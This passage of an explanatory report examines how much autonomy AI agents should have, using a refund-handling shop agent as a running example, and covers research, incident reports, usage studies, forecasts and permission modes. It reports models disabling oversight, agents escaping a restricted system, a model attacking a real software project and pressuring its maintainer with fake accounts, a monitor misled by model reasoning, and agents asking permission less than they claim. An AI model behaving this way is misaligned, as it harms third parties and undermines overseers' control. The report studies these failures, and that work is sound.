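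Training can make agents better at asking. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized model with 0.3 points for each useful question, deducted 0.1 for each useless or repeated one, and added a bonus based on the share of gaps it found. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to weigh the downsides of acting against those of escalating. It chose correctly almost every time when told how accurate its prediction was likely to be, but only about 84% of the time when it had to guess that accuracy. Anthropic's usage study found that Claude Code, whose training also encourages asking, stops to ask more often on complex tasks.

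But training rewards what an agent does, which may not reveal its aims. An agent might learn to ask only when a grader would notice. Even without that motive, models can be more careful in what they say than in what they do. All ten models Pochampally tested asked permission less often when they carried out a task than when they judged a proposed action, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a shop shouldn't rely on an agent's description of when it would ask.

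Outside checks don't need the agent's cooperation. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a separate model that reviews each action and decides whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. CORA works similarly. Such a guard may miss the same problems as the agent, so the shop still needs the firm limits in its software.

Written rules are an easy remedy for an agent that has good aims but poor judgment. When Pochampally gave three of the models an explicit policy on when to ask, their accuracy rose to between 97.3% and 100%. The shop could write "ask an employee if the photograph does not match the order" and leave the agent to judge only the cases that nobody foresaw. To test that judgment, the shop could slip some doubtful claims into the queue and count how many the agent passes on to an employee.

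## The view that fully autonomous agents should not be built

The views described so far would all give an agent more independence under the right conditions. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli, researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, accept agents that leave people some control but argue that developers should not build agents that leave them none.

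### Levels based on who controls the program

Mitchell and colleagues grade an agent by how much of a program's control flow the model decides and how much the developer wrote in advance. The last column applies their levels to the shop.

| Level | What the model controls | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | The model summarises a complaint, and the software displays the summary |
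| Router | Which of several written paths the program takes | The model sorts the complaint into "refund" or "exchange" |
| Tool caller | Which function runs, and with what details | The model picks the refund tool and fills in the amount |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | The model looks up the order, checks the policy, requests the refund and ends the case |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | The model writes and runs its own program to find and pay overdue refunds |

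At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. A fifth-level agent can write code its developers never considered and open security holes they did not foresee.

The paper then examines how the benefits and risks for 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and trust, change as autonomy increases. Risks to privacy, safety and security go up. An agent with access to a bank account could drain it, and steps that are harmless individually could combine into something harmful. The results for other values are mixed. More autonomy makes an accurate agent more efficient, but an inaccurate one may create extra work. Unfair treatment learned from training data comes mostly from the underlying model, so it is a risk at every level.

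Mitchell and colleagues conclude from this survey that risks to people increase as people give up more control. They find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. This is a reasoned judgment rather than a measurement, since they do not compare how often agents at different levels of autonomy cause harm. The finding of no clear benefit is also hard to square with their own summary, where they accept that assistance, efficiency and some other benefits may grow with autonomy.

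They could reconcile the two by arguing that people can get nearly all the benefit from agents one level down. That is plausible for the refund agent, which can settle claims with the tools it has, without writing a program. It is less plausible for a programming agent, whose job is to write and run code.

### Agents that choose their own goals

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reach a similar conclusion about a different kind of system. They use a three-level scheme from 1990. A system at level 1 achieves objectives that people set, one at level 2 also adapts to changes around it, and one at level 3 develops its own objectives. They call AI fully autonomous if it is at level 3 and lacks "responsible human oversight." The refund agent would be fully autonomous by this definition if it decided to reward loyal customers instead of settling claims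 and nobody at the shop supervised it.

Adewumi and colleagues give 12 arguments, ranging from human extinction to bias, cyberattacks and job losses. Some of their evidence is directly relevant, such as experiments in which leading models tried to disable oversight controls after researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. They also cite a rise in AI incidents reported by the media, from below 100 to over 600, that began soon after ChatGPT's launch. This is weak evidence because far more people were using AI by then, and the count does not separate autonomous systems from others.

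They also refuse to put a time limit on their position, because some of their arguments would always apply. For instance, they want people to stay involved even where full automation is possible and profitable, so that workers have a chance to learn new skills, and that argument would hold even for a perfectly safe agent.

### What a ban would forbid

A ban on fully autonomous agents would cover different agents under each of the two papers' definitions, and its coverage would change again under other definitions. The table compares an agent that pays refunds overnight, unsupervised, with a coding agent that asks its user before running each command.

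| What counts as full autonomy | Unattended refund agent | Coding agent that asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and running new code (Mitchell's levels) | Allowed | Banned |
| Doing so "beyond predefined constraints" (Mitchell's text) | Allowed | Allowed while it stays within its constraints |
| Leaving the user only an emergency off-switch (Feng) | Banned | Allowed |
| Acting with nobody approving or watching (Ghanem) | Banned | Allowed |
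| Setting its own objectives without responsible oversight (Adewumi) | Allowed | Allowed |

The definition in the first row now covers ordinary working tools. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude had written over 90% of the company's codebase by September. A ban on every agent that writes and runs code would forbid tools that programmers use all day, even those that constantly ask permission, but would allow an agent that writes no code to pay refunds unsupervised.

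The words "beyond predefined constraints" make the position far more reasonable but also harder to apply, because a developer may not know whether the constraints will hold. The OpenAI agents that escaped from a restricted system in July 2026 were within their constraints until they found a flaw. Some critics of levels also argue that no system is ever fully autonomous, and if they are right, a ban on full autonomy would not prohibit any system.

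The word "developed" is also a problem. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software built around language models, describes autonomy as a setting of that software, which an organisation can adjust for each task and tool. A user can make an agent much more autonomous by turning off its approval requests, without anyone developing a new agent. A rule about how people may deploy agents would cover this case better than a rule about what they may build. The review does describe full autonomy as "rarely appropriate" in deployed agents.

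### Autonomy or autonomy combined with stakes

Mitchell and colleagues end their paper with a nuclear false alarm. In 1980, US warning computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The incident is a strong reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but a much weaker reason to require the same control over an agent that sorts complaints, because its mistakes would do far less harm.

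Suppose one agent files 400 complaints a day and misfiles 2% of them, and each mistake costs five cents. Another agent pays two bulk-order refunds a day of $5,000 each, and one in 1,000 is a mistake that loses the full amount. An employee checks both agents' work and catches nine in ten mistakes. Without the employee, the expected loss rises from 4 cents to 40 cents a day for the filing agent and from $1 to $10 a day for the refund agent. Removing the employee gives both agents the same additional autonomy, but it adds 25 times as much expected harm for the refund agent.

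The claim that risk rises with autonomy is right if everything else stays the same and the person involved removes more errors than they introduce. It doesn't show how large the added risk is, and it is wrong where people are the more dangerous operators. Adewumi and colleagues themselves say that autonomous weapons at level 2, which can't set their own objectives, would be enough to threaten humanity's existence. The danger in that example comes more from the weapons than from their level of autonomy.

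But stakes and autonomy aren't fully separate, which supports Mitchell and colleagues' argument. The owner of a refund agent with three tools can work out the worst thing it could do, but nobody can do this for an agent that can write and run any program with internet access. That agent's autonomy raises the stakes because it lets the agent reach systems unrelated to its task.

### The case for letting agents run alone

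Defenders of full autonomy object that critics compare it with careful human supervision, when the usual alternative is ordinary human work. Waymo's cars, for example, have fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. If that record holds, requiring a person at the wheel to preserve control would lead to more injuries. Riesen (2022) makes a similar moral case for fully autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. Adewumi and colleagues reply that Riesen doesn't explain whose laws should count or how anyone would verify the weapons' reliability.

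Speed is another reason, since an attack on a computer network can succeed before anyone has read the first alert. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, the rules prohibited human help. Ghanem reports that the competing systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and patched most of them. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source code and patched 11, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Ghanem opposes full autonomy as a general goal but accepts that a framework that cannot accommodate this result would be useless in practice.

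*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer and more complex work. If the shop's agent handles 400 claims a day with ten tool calls each, and an employee spends two minutes approving each call, the approvals take 133 hours a day, or about 17 full-time employees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also calls a human in the loop "often impractical" and adds that human bias and error can make the results worse.

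Full autonomy could matter most to people who find it hard to supervise a computer. A customer who is blind or can't use their hands might want an agent to fill in a returns form, attach a photograph and arrange the collection. If the agent stops at every step for a click on an inaccessible screen, the customer has to ask a relative for help, which the agent was meant to make unnecessary. The customer may reasonably accept some mistakes in exchange for the independence a more autonomous agent would give them.

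Liu and colleagues (2023) go further and advocate AI that keeps learning by itself after deployment. According to Adewumi and colleagues, Liu's team acknowledges that such a system might meet its performance goals through wrong decisions or become unsafe while it adapts.

Mitchell and colleagues want reliable ways to override agents and clear boundaries for what agents may do. They don't demand that a person approve each step, which these arguments give good reason to avoid. Waymo can take its cars off the freeway, the organisers chose the tasks for the competition systems, and a disabled customer would still want to be able to stop the agent. Most of the defence supports autonomy within set limits, which the wording about "predefined constraints" allows. It gives little reason to remove those limits or the override.

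### An agent that attacked a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted. The institute's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, then stopped all related tests.

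The model had described the maintainer as a character in the exercise. To test whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation and added increasing evidence that the maintainer was a real person. With 16 pieces of evidence added, the model still attacked in every run they observed, although it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm someone real. When its notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm.

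Pochampally's tests found a similar gap between what models say about asking permission and what they do.

The incident less clearly supports a ban. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising", since the institute had allowed internet access and turned off the usual safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet. The incident therefore shows what an agent may do under very few restrictions, but not how often one would escape good restrictions. It does support Mitchell and colleagues' concern about agents that can reach far beyond their task.

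Human oversight also worked in this case, because people noticed and stopped the tests. Automated monitors that read a model's reasoning may be easier to mislead. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident, analysed by Anthropic, in which the monitor the company uses to review transcripts afterwards would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning justified it.

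### The dispute of November 2026

A related argument began among AI companies in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. They argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer, people should drive much less, if at all. By the same logic, they say, if AI could prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control would be irrational or even unethical.

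Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI also defended human agency. Mills connected the idea of a handover to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. Amodei also said people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

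Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a particular task (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He called handing over governance "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). His view of AI autonomy in tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish was "mixed". He thought more autonomy in such work would save many lives, but that companies might need to limit how independently AI builds its successors and slow some deployments so that people could adapt to job losses. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks.

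The executives' public positions are closer than one would expect from their argument. Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Amodei complained that rivals repeated slogans about human control without changing their products. None of these executives publicly defended rule by AI, and their companies all sell systems that automate tasks. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, thinks many in the industry expect a handover without wanting one. The Harvard Crimson's report on one of his lectures, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), quotes him as saying that people share "the intuition that it is inevitable".

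Amodei's distinction is useful, but it doesn't answer Mitchell and colleagues, who object to agents that do tasks. Delegating tasks can also turn into handing over control without anyone deciding to do so. If the refund agent settles every claim for three years and no employee remembers how to apply the returns policy, the agent's usual decisions have become the policy, and the shop no longer governs its own refunds.

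### Never, not yet, or not without an off switch

People who say that fully autonomous agents should not be built may mean never, not yet, or not without an off switch.

Adewumi and colleagues argue that fully autonomous agents should never be built. Mitchell and colleagues also take this position, saying that people should always keep some control, even over AI that matches human abilities in general. But both groups define full autonomy partly by the absence of human control or oversight, so the agent they rule out forever is one that nobody can restrain. They may disagree less than their titles suggest with someone who simply wants a reliable override.

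Saying that a system should not be built yet makes the decision depend on evidence. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* similarly says that companies should not deploy superintelligent systems until they can reliably control them and align them with human aims. Both concern systems far more powerful than an agent that handles refunds. For ordinary agents, the *Singapore Consensus* recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable.

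The demand for an off switch is the easiest to defend. Ghanem would have people keep the authority to halt an automated system as a last resort, because every check inside it may be compromised. Feng and colleagues' Level 5 agents meet this demand, so someone who accepts only this demand could allow the unattended refund agent.

An off switch does nothing until somebody uses it, though. Suppose fraudsters find a weakness at midnight, and the agent pays 150 false claims of $40 before an employee arrives at nine. The shop loses $6,000 even though the switch works. The shop would do better with a payment system that also stops automatically when the night's refunds pass $1,000.

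Partial autonomy has a similar weakness. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents wears down the attention and skills that supervision needs, and that developers should design agents around the needs of the people overseeing them. If that fails, the semi-autonomous agents that Mitchell and Ghosh preferred in 2025 could end up with supervisors who can't oversee them effectively.

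Researchers could help settle the practical dispute by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without a person who can override it, then counting the harm, including any the person causes by delaying or blocking good actions. If having that person didn't reduce harm in either open-ended work or narrow jobs, Mitchell and colleagues would have to give up the claim that risk rises as people cede control. Such a result wouldn't persuade someone who opposes full autonomy because of lost jobs or human dignity.

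People who say "not yet" should look for agents whose behaviour matches their stated judgments when they don't realise they are being tested, but so far the UK results count against this. They should also look for monitors that catch planted misbehaviour even when the agent offers an innocent explanation, but the probable failure of Anthropic's monitor currently counts against that.

Defenders of autonomy should change their minds if agents with safeguards on, working within limits carefully set by competent engineers, repeatedly escaped those limits or did serious damage faster than anyone could stop them. The case for letting agents run alone depends on the limits holding. A single escape from a badly configured test shouldn't be enough to change their minds.

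## How much autonomy agents exercise, and forecasts of more

The most detailed evidence on how independently agents already work is probably Anthropic's February 2026 study, which uses two data sources with opposite weaknesses. Records from Claude Code cover whole sessions, but only for one product that people use mostly for programming. The second source, a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude, covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't link the calls into sessions.

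### Short turns and a few long ones

A turn in Claude Code begins when Claude starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. One turn in 1,000 lasts that long, so a programmer who starts 50 turns a day would see one about once a month.

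The rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that it came partly from better models and partly from users learning to trust the tool and giving it bigger tasks. It calls the result a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Its other evidence is weaker. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. One would expect the same numbers if the models had simply improved and the staff had adjusted.

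An overhang isn't necessarily a mistake either. Even though the shop's agent gets 98% of refunds right, checking a $900 refund is still worth the employee's time.

These figures may already be out of date. The longest turns got slightly shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled, but much longer runs have since become possible. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a proposed code change that went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, though this is a single example from the team that builds the product. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, but it mainly examines whether people without programming experience can direct the agent.

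### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all of Claude Code's approval requests in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. In the shop example, the employee would have moved from in the loop to on the loop. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Automatic approval may also rise partly because people who never came to trust the tool are less likely to reach their 750th session.

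The 9% interruption rate is also less reassuring given why users interrupt. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they correct Claude or supply missing context in about 3% of turns. Interruption rates don't measure whether users notice dangerous actions, which a 2026 experiment on approval tested directly.

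Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops and asked for approval or confirmation before acting in only 11%. The fact that an agent often asks which design the user prefers therefore doesn't show that it will ask before actions such as deleting a file.

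### Actions that look safe one at a time

In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. A human seemed to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler.

Claude produced all these classifications, and Anthropic's staff couldn't read the underlying data for privacy reasons. In Anthropic's tests of the method, when Claude found no human involvement, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes detected a human who wasn't there. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound, which is a little too confident because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see them. The sample also includes security tests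 that look like real attacks, and it gives more weight to agents that make many calls. A programming agent that makes 500 calls counts 50 times as much as a refund agent that makes ten.

The 0.8% is the easiest of these figures to misread because it measures the share of actions that are irreversible, not the share of tasks that include one. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. If the refund agent makes ten calls per case and the last is an email, only 10% of its actions are irreversible, but every case ends with one. An agent that reads 124 files and then deletes the only copy of a database has a rate of 0.8%, so a low rate doesn't rule out serious harm.

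Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering and no more than a few percent were for customer service, so the study contains little evidence about agents like the shop's. Agents that sort customer service requests did score above 6 on a ten-point autonomy scale, towards the independent end, though Claude also assigned those scores.

### Scoring an agent's code

Another way to measure autonomy is to read the code around the model without running it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten applications built with AutoGen, a free software framework for agents. Three researchers scored each application as low, middle or high on five attributes. Two concern the agent's impact: which actions it can take, and how far its environment confines it. The other three concern oversight: whether its run has a fixed end, when it consults a person, and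 whether anyone can see what it does.

Most of the scores come from specific lines of code. AutoGen's human input setting can be "always", "terminate" or "never", and an agent set to "never" gets the highest autonomy score for that attribute. Seven of the ten applications scored high on human input, and eight scored high on actions because they could run any kind of code.

The method works better for some attributes than for others. The three researchers' agreement scores were 0.65 on human input but only 0.30 on actions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on actions was lower because developers can add tools that are hard to spot. The researchers could therefore establish whether an agent had to ask more easily than what it could do without asking. These results are only a first indication because they cover ten applications.

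Even the setting for human input can be misleading. An agent set to "always" asks for input after every step, but if its developer has also given it an automatic reply, it may continue when nobody answers. A company that thought it had required approval would then only have the chance to veto the agent's steps. An application may also have one agent that talks to the user and several others that work without consulting anyone.

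Cihon and colleagues also found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings for oversight. If that holds more widely, the few people who choose a framework's defaults strongly influence how much autonomy agents have. A test of the model alone would miss this. But inspecting the code can't show whether the employee reads the requests, so it measures autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it, rather than the autonomy Anthropic tries to observe.

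### Time horizons measure difficulty

The best-known figures on long tasks come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR gives agents over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's time horizon is the time at which that chance is 50%.

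A five-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take humans five hours, and agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes when Anthropic compared the two. Anthropic thinks the figures together suggest that people give models less freedom than the models can handle, but it warns against comparing the two figures directly. A model that took 40 minutes to finish tasks that take humans five hours would fit both figures even if people already gave it as much freedom as it could handle.

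The newest models are nearly too capable for the test to measure. METR (2026) said in January that its expanded set had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. The last update listed, from May 2026, added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The latest usable figure therefore reflects the limits of the test more than those of the models.

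A shop couldn't use these numbers to set a refund limit. It can't accept getting half its refunds wrong, and METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, all very short. Success also varies widely between tasks of similar length, which the average doesn't show. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. To decide when to leave an agent unsupervised, an owner needs to know which of these groups a job belongs to. METR's tasks also have clearer instructions than most work and are scored automatically, and the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks.

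### Who steers and who signs off

Companies often report how much of their code AI writes, but that figure is a poor measure of autonomy. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, yet about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on its newest model, likewise finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but humans remain involved. Similarly, the refund agent could write every reply to customers while an employee rewrote the instructions for nine in ten of them.

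Some changes in the 88% may have needed a person because the AI couldn't finish them, and others because Google's procedures required one. A better model would shrink only the first group.

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two VentureBeat surveys about letting agents change live systems. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents either let some changes through on automated tests alone or were building towards that within a year. That fell to 56% in August, while the share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

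The 56% includes 24% that were still building towards allowing such changes. Only 32% already allowed them, and only for particular low-risk agents or changes. About 118 of the 140 people who answered in August worked for organisations with agents, so the margin of error would be about nine points either way even if they were a random sample. Neither survey used a random sample, because both relied on VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and different people answered each time. The fall also appeared among people with the final say on AI purchases, from 88% to 61%, so a different mix of job roles doesn't explain it. But few companies rewrite their approval rules in a month, and some of the drop probably reflects who happened to answer.

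Respondents had some reason for caution. Among those whose organisations test agents before release, 61% said that in the past year at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. Plumb points out that the survey doesn't establish why opinion changed.

| Measure | What it can show about permission | What it can show about capability |
|---|---|---|
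| Length of Claude Code turns | How long users let it run, mixed with task size and speed | Little, since a better model may finish sooner |
| Automatic approval | How often users give up approving each action | Nothing directly |
| Human involvement in API calls | Roughly how often a person takes part, but not whether they could refuse | Nothing about what the agent could do alone |
| Code scoring | What the developer lets the agent do without asking | Which actions are possible, but not how well it performs them |
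| Time horizons | Nothing | How hard a software task it can do half the time |
| Google's code changes | How often people take part, but not whether a rule requires it | An upper limit on how often the AI needs help |
| VentureBeat's survey | What organisations say they allow or plan to allow | Nothing directly |

A shop can more simply measure how much independence it gives its own agent by calculating the share of consequential actions that took effect without anyone's approval. If 380 of the day's 400 refunds went out without approval, the share is 95%, whichever model the agent uses.

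### Forecasts by stage

Forecasts of more autonomous AI usually name a stage and a date. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had given its staff a five-stage scale: chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as a highly educated person, agents that can act for a user over several days, "innovators" that help with invention, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced internal goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but said the company might miss them.

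These stages describe what AI can do, not how much it is allowed to do without approval. AI at the fifth stage could run the shop, but the owner might still insist on signing every refund above $100. The word "intern" blurs this distinction, because people check an intern's work partly out of doubt about the intern's ability and partly out of custom. A schedule that moves from intern to researcher also risks making the next stage a goal in itself, which worried the Defense Science Board.

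The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines its stages by a company's hypothetical choice between human workers and AI. An "Automated Coder" arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" arrives when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. These definitions are clearer than most, but they still describe capability rather than how much independence companies grant. A shop that would rather lose its employees than its refund agent might still keep both and have the employees approve large refunds.

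The group's dates have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress, though their median dates were later. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and in April it moved to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts slightly earlier and began to rely less on time horizons, explaining that nobody knows what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would.

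The largest change came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, whereas in August the earliest forecast among them was a 50% chance of one before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. From this they calculate that AI alone has made progress there 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that by November below 4%. Several simple extrapolations put the researcher's arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to fit the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027.

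Agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them rely on the same few measurements from one company. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Google found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole. The two companies may differ, but a forecast for the industry should also account for Google's result. The missed prediction is also a reason to doubt precise dates from the same model, although in this case the model predicted slower progress than occurred.

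The 2027 capability forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues want one because they think companies are not on track to align such a system with human aims.

### Bottlenecks and missed dates

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than its capabilities will. For example, AI might find a promising drug in a week, but clinical trials would still take years. They don't want to preserve every such delay, and they ask how to speed up drug testing.

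Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that success on tasks with easily checked answers carries over to open-ended work. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. This is direct evidence that an automated researcher has not yet arrived, but weaker evidence about 2027, because the first results show little about how fast agents are improving. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which should be more informative than another extrapolation.

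The two groups could both be right, but about different kinds of organization. An AI company can give its agents more freedom in an afternoon because it controls the code, the computers and the rules. A shop that wants its agent to issue $5,000 refunds without approval may have to persuade its bank, insurer and accountant. A Superhuman AI Researcher could therefore exist for some time before the shop changed its refund limit. The bottleneck argument is less reassuring about AI companies, where few outsiders have to agree to such changes.

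Forecasts about driverless cars show how wrong predicted dates can be. In 2016, Ford announced that it would have cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened. Waymo does run a driverless ride service, however, so the missed dates did not mean that driverless cars would never come.

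That service depends on permission as well as capability. California's freeway ban did not change what Waymo's cars could do, so a forecast of their capabilities would have been just as accurate after the ban as before it.

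## Whether human approval catches dangerous actions

A permission prompt lets a person stop a dangerous action. In an experiment Anthropic reported in August 2026, people stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic concluded that most prompts should be removed. Its critics think the prompts are badly designed and that developers should fix them.

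### From asking each time to not asking at all

Coding agents let their users choose a permission mode, a setting that fixes which actions need a prompt. Claude Code's main modes would look like this in the shop:

| Mode | What happens before an action | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | Every file change and command waits for the user | An employee approves each reply and each refund |
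| Accept edits | File changes go ahead, but most commands still wait | Replies go out, but refunds wait |
| Automated review ("auto mode") | A second model blocks actions it considers dangerous | Another model checks each refund |
| Bypass | Nobody and nothing reviews the action | The agent pays at once |

OpenAI's Codex has similar modes, called Auto-review and Full Access, for the last two.

Claude Code originally asked users for approval each time by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced automated review, explains that users could not start a large task and walk away, so some turned off every check. At the time, Anthropic advised people to use auto mode in isolated environments. A few months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode,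 unless the user had already chosen another mode.

By then, many users had loosened the controls themselves. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any command in a programming language such as Python. Anthropic considers these language rules practically the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which fits the company's earlier finding that people manually approve fewer actions as they gain experience.

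Users who still saw prompts approved 97% of them, up from the 93% that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported earlier in the year. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. The shop's agent gets 98% of refunds right, so a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them. To find out whether people read the prompts, someone has to add one they should refuse, without telling them.

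### How the automated reviewer works

Auto mode lets some actions through without review, such as reading a file or editing one inside the user's project, where the user can see and undo the change. The second model, the classifier, reviews most of the rest in two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut that to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through.

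The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. This avoids the weakness of the monitor that would probably have missed Mythos 5's attack because the model's reasoning justified the attack. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

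In most of its misses, the classifier detects the danger but wrongly treats the action as approved by the user. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, which doesn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a manager who tells the refund agent to clear the queue before the weekend hasn't agreed to pay every claim in it.

### One dangerous command per tester

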